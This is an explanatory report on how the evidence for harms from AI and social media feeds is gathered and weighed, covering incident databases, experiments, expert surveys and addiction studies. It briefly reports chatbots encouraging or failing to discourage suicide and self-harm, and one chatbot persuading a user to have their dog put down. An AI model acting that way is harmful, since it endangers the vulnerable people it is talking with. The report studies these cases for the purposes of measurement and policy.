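# The Evidence for Societal Harms Attributed to AI Systems

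## What counts as a harm from AI, and what would show that one has happened?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that predicts, recognises, ranks or converses, usually after learning from large amounts of data. Over the past decade, critics, regulators and researchers have said that AI harms society by addicting and manipulating people, interfering with elections, spreading extremism, discriminating, and taking decisions away from people. Some of these claims rest on large experiments and others on a handful of news stories, and the word "AI" covers software that works in quite different ways.

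Most of the claims concern one of three kinds of system. A recommender system chooses and orders the posts, videos or products a person sees, as in the main feeds of TikTok and Instagram. A scoring system predicts something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan or commit another crime, to inform a decision. Recognition systems, which match a face or a voice to an identity, belong with scoring systems because both produce a judgement about someone who may never have used the software. A language model is trained on text and can write and converse, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a product built on one.

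Findings about one kind of AI are often used as evidence about another. If heavy users of a social media app are unhappier than light users, that is evidence about feeds and whatever else people do in the app, such as comparing themselves with their friends. It gives little reason to expect the same of a chatbot, where users have no friends to compare themselves with. Even the broadest reviews cover only part of the field. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, and leaves out bias, which the previous edition had covered. Yet simpler software also does plenty of damage. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reviewed incidents from a public database and concluded that the risk of harm is only weakly related to a model's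 capability.

### Risks, incidents and measured harms

*Summary of Adding Structure to AI Harm*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, defines an AI harm as a harm, or the potential for one, with a direct link to the behaviour of an AI system. The framework separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. It also separates tangible harm, which an observer can verify, from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly or which has no physical effect. Lost savings, for example, are tangible. Much of what people fear from AI is intangible, so researchers have to build a scale before they can measure it.

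Scam advertising illustrates the difference between a risk, an incident and a measured harm. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission provisionally concluded that Meta had failed to do this for scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-made images of public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). The Commission found millions of these scam advertisements, which had appeared on users' screens billions of times. This shows that people were exposed to the scams, which implies a risk. If a pensioner then sees a fake video of a minister praising an investment and loses €20,000, that is an incident. A measured harm would be an estimate of how many people lost money, and how much, beyond what the same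 fraudsters would have taken from them by telephone.

Companies' annual risk assessments under the DSA reach only the first of these stages. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that the documents do not address whether firms are keeping users safe. Google's filing now includes the risk of people using AI to think about suicide, which is a reason to look for cases but does not show how many there have been. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026. That figure measures labelling rather than harm, and it is unclear what share of the platform's AI-made videos it represents.

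Hoffmann separately sorts incidents by six mechanisms of harm, three intentional and three unintentional. In the intentional cases, a developer may build a system to do harm, as with apps that make fake nude images of real people. A user may use an ordinary system to do harm, as users of the forum 4chan did in 2023 when they made hateful imitations of celebrities with commercial voice software. An attacker may also interfere with a system. In the unintentional cases, the system makes an error, the people who should supervise it fail to, or it works as designed but does damage in the setting where people use it.

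These mechanisms can overlap, as Hoffmann acknowledges, and they do in the scam advertisements. A fraudster misuses an image generator to make the advertisement, and an advertising system, working normally, delivers it to a likely viewer. Blaming the generator requires some idea of what the fraudster would have managed with older tools, while blaming the advertising system requires some idea of how many people would have seen the advertisement under different rules.

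### Compared with what?

Harm from an AI system is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the system, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual for a single person, because a teenager who used Instagram last year cannot also have gone without it. Researchers therefore compare people who were exposed to a system with people who were not, and the quality of a study depends mostly on how well the second group shows what would have happened to the first without the system.

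Whether an AI system appears harmful can depend on the counterfactual it is compared with. A ranked feed can look harmful compared with no feed, but harmless compared with the same posts in chronological order. For a scoring system, the relevant comparison is usually the official who would otherwise have decided alone. That official has prejudices too, so the system can discriminate and still discriminate less than the official would have. For a lonely person talking to a chatbot late at night, the alternative might be a friend, a search engine or nobody.

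### What each kind of evidence can show

Incident reports have no comparison group. One report can show that something is possible and prompt a proper study, but even many reports can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many uses caused no trouble. Hoffmann adds that the database she used for her analysis depends on journalism, so its contents follow media attention. She also notes that it rarely includes gradual harms, such as the effect of AI companions (chatbots that serve as friends or partners) on human relationships.

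An audit feeds a system controlled inputs and compares the outputs. A researcher might submit thousands of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, or run a "sockpuppet", a social media account with no real person behind it, and record what its feed shows. Since the researcher controls the input, a consistent difference in output must come from the system. An audit does not show what happens afterwards, such as whether a recruiter followed the score or how many real applicants missed out on a job.

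In an experiment, researchers randomly assign some participants to receive a treatment, such as a conversation with a chatbot, and others not to. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. Laboratory and survey experiments are cheap, precise, and good evidence of what a system can do, but participants are often paid to attend to material they would have scrolled past at home, and researchers often measure the outcome with a questionnaire minutes later.

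Field experiments randomise people in their ordinary lives, for instance by paying half of a group of volunteers to leave an app for a month. They provide the best evidence on average effects in everyday life, but they have gaps that matter for AI. Most last only weeks, and they leave out people who refuse to take part and, often, children. A volunteer who quits a platform also still lives among friends who use it, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once.

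Surveys that follow the same people over time can cover years and include young people. They can establish that heavy use came before low mood, but they cannot rule out that something else, such as a divorce in the family, caused both. Natural experiments come closer to showing cause by comparing groups whose access to a service differs through circumstance, as when it reaches some towns before others or an outage cuts some people off. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which researchers can make plausible but cannot prove.

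Courts decide whether a particular defendant breached a duty to a particular claimant and, in a civil case for damages, usually whether the breach more likely than not contributed to the injury. Litigation can force the disclosure of internal documents that researchers would not otherwise see. However, a verdict doesn't show how common a harm is, and a settlement doesn't determine whether the claim was true. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a 2026 settlement of litigation over alleged harm to young users. Subject to court approval, Meta agreed to pay several billion dollars and introduce default time limits for American teenagers, but the agreement doesn't establish whether Meta caused the alleged harm.

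### How large is an effect?

Researchers report effects in several units, and the choice can make one result look alarming or trivial. Suppose that 10% of people who do not use some product sleep badly, and that a study yields an odds ratio of 2 for those who do use it. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not, here 10 to 90, or 0.111. An odds ratio of 2 doubles this to 0.222. To turn odds back into a share, divide them by one plus themselves:

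0.222 ÷ 1.222 = 0.18

If the baseline is 10%, twice the odds of sleeping badly means that about 18% of users sleep badly, not 20%. That is a rise of 8 percentage points, or a relative increase of 82%. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two shares when an outcome is rare, but the two differ more as the outcome becomes more common. From a baseline of 50%, for example, an odds ratio of 2 gives 67%.

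Studies usually report effects on outcomes measured on a scale, such as wellbeing, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores differ. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Studies should also give a confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fits the data. If the interval includes zero, the study has not demonstrated an effect, but if it is also wide, there could still be a large one.

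### Small averages and serious harm to a few

An average effect near zero can hide serious harm to a small minority. Suppose a product has a billion users and badly affects 1 in 1,000 of them, or a million people. A trial in which 500 volunteers use the product and 500 don't would include, on average, 0.5 badly affected users, and there is a 61% chance that it would include none. If one user were badly affected, researchers couldn't distinguish that case from coincidence. If none were, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 6 in 1,000, which is six million people in a billion.

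Average wellbeing is no more help. If each affected person's wellbeing fell by two standard deviations, a very large decline, the average across all users would fall by 0.002 standard deviations. The margin of chance error in a trial of this size (its standard error) is about 0.06, some 30 times larger. Harm is even harder to detect if people also suffer the same outcome for other reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1%, a trial needs roughly 163,000 people in each group.

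None of this is evidence that the million exist. If a harm is too rare for any feasible trial to detect, no feasible trial can refute it either, so anyone who alleges it needs other evidence, such as medical records, company-wide logs or studies of the people most likely to be vulnerable.

### Two burdens of proof

People who agree on all of the above can still disagree about whether to act when a harm is plausible or wait until it has been demonstrated. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to harm.

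One argument for acting on plausible harm, without waiting for proof, is that AI products reach many people and change quickly. By early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. A careful study can take years, by which time the company may have replaced the product. Some harms, suicide above all, are irreversible. The company also holds much of the data needed to show whether its product causes harm, so waiting for proof rewards it for keeping that data to itself. Medicines regulators put the burden of proof on the manufacturer for similar reasons. The EU's Digital Services Act covers "foreseeable" negative effects as well as actual ones, which is why the Commission could provisionally find Meta in breach without showing harm to any particular user.

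The case for waiting to regulate is that plausible harm is very easy to allege, since one can describe a way for almost any new medium to corrupt its audience. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling (2026) favour regulation, but they argue in *Open Sesame?* that a moral panic over "filter bubbles" drove both public debate and research because data was lacking. Restrictions also affect people whom the product helps, and they can backfire. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub has refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would push people to less safe sites, and that its independent auditor rejected this defence. A regulator who acts before finding out where blocked users go will sometimes get it wrong.

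It seems reasonable to ask for more proof of harm before a ban than before a default time limit that users can switch off. If the harm turns out to be imaginary, the time limit will have done little damage, while a ban would have done a lot. A decision to adopt either measure is not a finding that harm occurred, though people often treat it as one in public debate.

### Who holds the data

A platform's records contain what each person saw, in what order, and what they did next. Platforms also constantly run field experiments, known as A/B tests, in which some users get one version of a feature and the rest get another. Outsiders mostly see the posts, without knowing who saw them, and even that access has shrunk. Boutopoulou notes that Twitter, now X, withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, the following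 year. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) reports that a British taskforce, after a year's work on the problem, concluded that researchers still face significant barriers.

Article 40 of the DSA is the main attempt to change this. It gives researchers who study "systemic risks" in the EU two routes to data from the largest platforms and search engines. They apply to the company for public data, such as politicians' posts, and to a national regulator for non-public data. The regulator vets them and then requests the data for them. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* explains that this second route extends to personalised recommendation histories and internal documents. That makes it more valuable than the first for measuring harm.

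The public route partly works. Klinger and colleagues cite company disclosures in which TikTok's acceptance rate rose from 34% in the second half of 2024 to 76% in the first half of 2025, and YouTube's from 33% to 61%. But acceptance does not guarantee good data. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran one sockpuppet account on Instagram before the 2024 American election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election. They collected over 4,000 posts and looked for the same posts through the companies' official research tools. Up to about half of the posts were missing, as was up to about 83% of the accompanying information. Two politically interested accounts are a small sample, the Instagram search came months after the collection, and both companies have since revised what they count as public. Still, a researcher who relied on those tools would have studied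 a different feed from the one the accounts received. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over researchers' access.

In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reported from a conference in Hamburg in mid-September that regulators had approved no applications for non-public data. The application route opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), one team recounts applying for TikTok data on the day the route opened and being rejected some 80 working days later for failing five of the seven conditions. The conditions include proof of independence from commercial interests and of secure data storage. Applicants must also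 show that they have funding, which funders may be reluctant to give before access is certain. They have to specify exactly which data they need, but without access they may not know what exists, according to *Puppets or partners* (2026). The law requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data for this purpose, but Bruns describes the catalogues so far as highly superficial.

Article 40 was written with platforms in mind and fits the three kinds of system unevenly. The Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026, with duties to follow by January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*), but it had to classify the chatbot as a search engine because the law has no category for large AI services. Article 40 doesn't cover scoring systems in courts, banks and personnel departments. Researchers who study those systems depend on public records, audits,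 and whatever the institutions that use the software agree to release.

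## What do the catalogues of AI harms record, and how reliable are they?

Catalogues of AI harms may be lists of studies, taxonomies that classify the harms that could occur, or databases of individual incidents. People often quote their figures as measures of how much harm AI does, but none of the three kinds can measure that.

### The Ledger of Harms

The *Ledger of Harms* (2021) is a prominent list of studies from the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns against technology built to capture attention. It consists of short claims about the harms of technology, each with a citation, and readers can send in more studies or corrections. The Center last updated it in June 2021, more than a year before the launch of ChatGPT, so it covers social media, phones and screens. Many entries have little to do with AI, such as one that links preschoolers' screen time to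 weaker development in parts of the brain involved in language.

The Ledger lists only harms, so a reader can't tell how many studies tested for the same effects and found none. It also gives equal prominence to very different kinds of evidence, such as an internal Facebook presentation about extremist groups and a randomised experiment in which people left Facebook for a month. Some of the wording goes well beyond the research. The introduction to the section on children warns of "permanent changes in brain structure", but the preschool study scanned each child only once, so it could not show any change.

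Four of the entries have had very different fates since.

The first claim is that fake news spreads six times faster than true news. *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) followed about 126,000 chains of tweets between 2006 and 2017, and found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The main sample contained only stories that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate, which leaves out most ordinary news. The study also found that false stories spread through longer chains of retweets. Juul and Ugander reanalysed the data in *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size* (2021) and found that this difference almost disappeared when they compared true and false stories that had reached similar numbers of people, though false stories did reach more people overall. The claim still holds for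 fact-checked stories on Twitter, but it is weak evidence that recommender systems cause harm, because Twitter showed posts in chronological order for most of those years.

The entry on bots is much less reliable. According to the Ledger, 45% of tweets about coronavirus "are from bots spreading fake information". This misstates a claim that Carnegie Mellon University announced in May 2020, that nearly half of the *accounts* discussing the virus were probably bots. That claim is not about tweets, and it does not imply that all the bots were spreading falsehoods. It is also unproven, because it depends on software that estimates which accounts are automated. Suppose that 15 of every 100 accounts are bots, and that the software catches 12 of them but also flags 28 of the 85 humans. It would then report that 40% of accounts are bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) found that errors of this kind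 were common in a different, widely used detector (*The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*).

Another entry states that the mere presence of a phone, even switched off, "drastically" reduces memory and problem-solving. *Brain Drain* (Ward, Duke and colleagues, 2017) reported two experiments in which people who left their phones in another room did modestly better on tests of these abilities than people with phones on their desks. Ruiz Pardo and Minda (2022) repeated the second experiment and found no effect of where the phone was, and Hartmann and colleagues (2020) found none on two other kinds of memory. Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023) pooled the available experiments in a meta-analysis and still found a small negative effect, so a phone's presence may reduce performance, but not drastically.

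The last of the four is that each word of moral outrage adds 17% to a tweet's retweets. In *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) studied over 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that are both moral and emotional, a wider class than outrage, and found about 20% more retweets per word on average. The Ledger's 17% matches their result for same-sex marriage. In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) showed that a deliberately absurd model, based on how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared, predicted retweets about as well. Brady and colleagues then ran a preregistered replication, pooled it with other studies, and estimated an increase of about 13% per word. I am inclined to believe the correlation but to doubt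 that adding the word causes the retweets.

Much of this later work appeared after the Center stopped updating the Ledger, so readers who rely on it will not find it there.

### Taxonomies

A taxonomy sorts kinds of harm without showing that any of them has happened. The largest is the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them in two ways. One classification covers causes: whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether on purpose, and whether before or after release. The other has seven domains:

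- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- failures and limitations of AI systems

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* divides these into 24 subdomains. The figure of 1,725 reflects how much experts have written about risk, since a danger can appear many times if many frameworks mention it. AI welfare has its own subdomain, just as fraud does.

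Shelby and colleagues (2023) instead reviewed 172 research papers, mostly from computing, for *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, and grouped the harms into five types. Representational harms demean a group, as stereotypes do, while allocative harms deprive people of resources or opportunities such as loans or jobs. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some people than for others. The other two types are harms to relations between people, such as harassment, and harms to society, such as misinformation. The review is a good guide to which harms researchers have considered, but a harm that many papers discuss is not necessarily common.

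Taxonomies are useful as checklists and a shared vocabulary, but counting incidents by category can be misleading. The MIT subdomain for "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" includes a criminal impersonating a company director, a student plagiarising an essay and a teenager making a fake nude of a classmate. A rise in that category's count could come from any of these.

### How the incident databases work

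Volunteers submit material, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which launched in 2020. Human editors then decide whether each submission describes a real or alleged harm, or a near miss, in which an AI system played a part. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors had happened to read about an incident and sent in the article. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what these contributors read.

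The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates the process with its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event (OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). Language models then decide whether each group describes an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly have led to an incident) or neither. Mengesha and colleagues point out that because the system works in four-day windows, a lawsuit filed months after a death can enter the monitor as a new incident.

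The catalogues' counts differ widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, though neither total is final because editors keep adding older cases. The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

Companies contribute very little to these records. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the two databases with a third and removed duplicates and reports without real harm, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. When they compared these incidents with companies' filings to the American securities regulator, they found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%. The filings are also a poor substitute for a database because they mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to public information. This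 is probably because system failures cost investors money more often.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents in a database is roughly the product of three things:

reported incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms reported

AIID incidents rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If use doubled and the share of harm reported stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22%. The whole increase could also have come from better reporting, with no change in use or harm per use. The database has no figures for use or unreported harm, so we can't use it to distinguish between these possibilities.

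In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, attributes part of the rise in recorded incidents to greater media scrutiny. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, describes a possible bias in the other direction, since journalists may stop covering individual failures as AI becomes routine. A survey of businesses that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey shows a less dramatic trend than the databases. The share reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, though affected businesses reported more incidents each.

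Mengesha and colleagues show that the number of entries in a catalogue can differ greatly from the number of people harmed. They searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AIID had the opposite problem, because a few of its entries represented thousands of people. One concerned a statement by OpenAI about all of its users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

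They also tried to estimate the missing denominator. From OpenAI's published figures, they estimated that American conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, and that those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a bad response therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. These are rough estimates that assume other chatbots resemble ChatGPT, and the team's model gave only a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation was not. Still, the jump from 8 to 77 alone would suggest that chatbots were becoming more dangerous per conversation, when they may well have been becoming less so.

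### What the incidents contain

According to Booth, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports about people's relationships with AI systems, including chatbot-related delusions, rose. Over the longer term, reports of malicious use grew most, reaching eight times their 2022 level. Since 2023, deepfake videos have accounted for more incidents than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

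An unfair credit score rarely makes the news, and the applicant may never learn of it, so the drop in recorded discrimination in 2025 does not show that AI systems discriminated less. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* describes shifts between 14 themes as changes in media coverage.

A language model reads the AIID's reports and assigns the categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which publishes the results, says the model agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two human experts agree with each other, but the supporting article has not yet been published. The Initiative also acknowledges, in *How is AI harming us?*, that nobody has completed a systematic validation. Classification errors may account for small year-on-year changes, but probably not for large trends such as the growth of deepfakes.

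Human coders have examined a smaller set of incidents in more detail. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers all 499 incidents in which generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) was at fault, drawn from the AIID and a similar database. Two researchers coded the cases, assigning up to two harms to each. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, or 40%, and false statements by the AI system contributed to 56. The most common specific harms were impersonation or identity theft (108) and political manipulation or interference (95). Most incidents harmed people who had not been using the system, such as the subject of a fake video.

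The largest category is "autonomy", with 178 cases, but nearly all of them concern impersonation or rights over creative work and likeness rather than people losing control of their decisions. Where a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed that it had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, the coders treated the decision as a mistake, although the report didn't show that it was. The 95 cases of political manipulation or interference therefore include some in which no vote was shown to have changed.

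Li and colleagues recorded one case of addiction, one of over-reliance and one of job loss. These counts are almost no help in estimating how common such harms are, because gradual harms are rarely recorded as incidents. Dependence on a chatbot, for example, doesn't begin on a particular day. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges the same gap.

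Researchers can look for slower harms in what users write. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to pick out 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms from 5.7 million. They found complaints that incident databases tend to miss, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. The method is better for discovering harms than for counting them, because about 30% of the selected posts in a check of 50 were not about AI harm, and the researchers deliberately included fears as well as experiences. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male and American.

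### Asking experts instead

Surveys of experts are one alternative to such patchy records. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For whichever of the 24 MIT subdomains they claimed expertise in, participants spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

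Assuming no new efforts to reduce the risks, these came out as the most severe:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

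The order of the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The rankings also depend on the question asked. Over-reliance on AI came 20th for severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them.

The probabilities are harder to accept. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, there would be at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks this way because the outcomes are probably correlated. They also defined catastrophe broadly. It could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or something less tangible, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide, so two experts who both answered 10% may have had different events in mind.

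Even with a better definition, the survey would measure only what experts believe. Some of them volunteered, and volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The experts rated the areas they work in, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these experts have no track record as forecasters. Seeing each other's answers can correct misunderstandings, but it can also make their opinions converge without new evidence. The experts may be right, and for unprecedented events there may be no better source than informed judgement. For harms that are said to have happened already, such as discrimination or false information, a study of the people affected is better evidence than a ranking by experts.

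The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also relies on experts, but they review evidence rather than score risks. Over 100 contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They assess what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them, and they leave policy recommendations to governments. The report is a better starting point than a list like the Ledger because it discusses uncertainty and conflicting findings. But it collects no data of its own, so where the underlying studies are weak, it can do little more than point that out. It also leaves out most of the systems behind the older claims about addiction, extremism and discrimination, and any research published since it came out in February 2026.

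## Are people addicted to feeds run by recommendation algorithms?

People who call feeds addictive usually mean that ranking posts for engagement makes people use an app more than they want to, and that the extra use harms them. Either claim can be true without the other. Someone may regret spending an hour on TikTok every evening but not be harmed by it, while someone else may feel dreadful after twenty minutes that they chose freely.

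When a person opens an app that ranks posts for engagement, the recommender system generally gathers a large pool of posts and predicts how likely that person is to watch, like, comment on or share each one. It multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals first. The person's reactions then become training data. Critics worry that the system learns from what people do rather than from what they would endorse on reflection. If someone stays up until two in the morning watching forty videos, the system records forty successes even if the person regrets it the next day.

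### What counts as an addiction

Clinicians diagnose addiction by looking for loss of control, a habit that crowds out the rest of a person's life, and persistence despite harm. They don't diagnose it from hours of use. A behavioural addiction is an addiction to an activity rather than a drug.

The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, the ICD-11, recognises gambling disorder and gaming disorder. A diagnosis of gaming disorder requires impaired control over gaming, growing priority over other activities, and continued or increased gaming despite negative consequences. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally last at least 12 months. Of the two disorders, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5-TR, recognises only gambling disorder. It lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more research. Neither manual recognises an addiction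 to social media. That is weak evidence that social media isn't addictive, because the American manual didn't include gambling in its chapter on addictions until 2013.

Estimates of how many people are addicted to social media vary widely because there is no agreed definition. *Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across 32 Nations* (Cheng, Lau and colleagues, 2021) pooled 63 samples and found a rate of 5% with the strictest classification and about 25% with the loosest. Many of these studies use questionnaires adapted from research on other addictions, which ask how often people think about social media or use it to forget their problems. *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire* (Satchell, Fido and colleagues, 2021) adapted one to ask about spending time with friends, and 69% of participants counted as addicted to their friends under the usual scoring.

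People also call themselves addicted more readily than their symptoms justify. In *Overestimates of Social Media Addiction Are Common but Costly*, Anderson and Wood (2025) surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% reported enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction. In a second study, prompting users to think of their use as an addiction made them feel less in control of it.

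The companies' own figures differ too. Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019), researchers at Facebook, estimated that 3.1% of American users had a serious problem, meaning they felt unable to control their use and it damaged their sleep, work or relationships. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) cites a later internal estimate that 12.5% of users had compulsive use that affected such parts of their lives. Even the lowest of these rates would mean a large number of people on a platform with billions of users.

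### Do people use these apps more than they want to?

The evidence that people overuse these feeds is stronger than the evidence that they are addicted to them. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports the most informative experiment, which tracked phone use among about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020. The experiment measured time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and tested separately for habit and for poor self-control.

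To test for habit, the researchers paid a random group to cut their use for three weeks. If people use these apps partly because they used them yesterday, the effect should outlast the payments. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the paid period and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks afterwards. To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits on their own apps, without paying them to do so. People who use an app as much as they want have no reason to set a limit that restricts them. Yet this group cut its use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and the effect lasted all 12 weeks. The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and used it to attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

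The 16% was measured directly and, unlike the 31%, does not depend on the model. It suggests that many people have a moderate problem with self-control, but it does not show that they meet a clinical standard for addiction. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, when people had less to do, and it included web browsers, which have no feed.

People may also use an app they dislike because everyone else is on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American students how much they would have to be paid to give up an app for a month (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*). The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But the average student would pay to have most students on their campus, including themselves, leave the app. Students who stay only because their peers are there don't have a self-control problem. The presence of peers could also explain much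 of the regret in a poll that Haidt and Rausch conducted with the Harris Poll, in which 47% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished that TikTok had never existed.

### What happens when people leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid roughly a third of about 1,700 American Facebook users, chosen at random, to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day and improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. The people who had deactivated also used Facebook about 22% less after the experiment ended.

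*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports two much larger experiments, which found smaller effects. They were run before the 2020 election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Deactivating for six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The comparison group also deactivated for the first week, which may have slightly reduced the difference. Women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect, although the researchers describe that analysis as exploratory.

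These results make it hard to argue that either platform does serious damage to the average adult. They are much weaker evidence about addicts. The 2018 study excluded the 39% of recruits who wanted $102 or more to stay off Facebook for a month, and those are presumably the people most attached to it.

### The algorithm or the whole platform?

Someone who deactivates Facebook loses not only the ranked feed but also group chats, birthday reminders and other people's holiday photos. To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers need to change only the feed.

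Few studies have tested whether people use feeds more than they want to. In the 2020 chronological-feed experiments, users without algorithmic ranking spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. Ranking therefore increases use, but that doesn't show people didn't want the extra time, since people also spend longer on a newspaper when its editor improves it. Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing this in *"I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted"*. They assigned 58 students to one of three versions of Facebook for two weeks. Those whose version had no news feed found it easier to stay on task, though some worried about missing things.

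In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues (2025) had a random group of Netflix users turn off autoplay. These users watched less per day and in shorter sessions. The study had fewer than 100 participants, and Netflix is not a social network, so it is only modest evidence that autoplay prolongs use on Instagram or TikTok.

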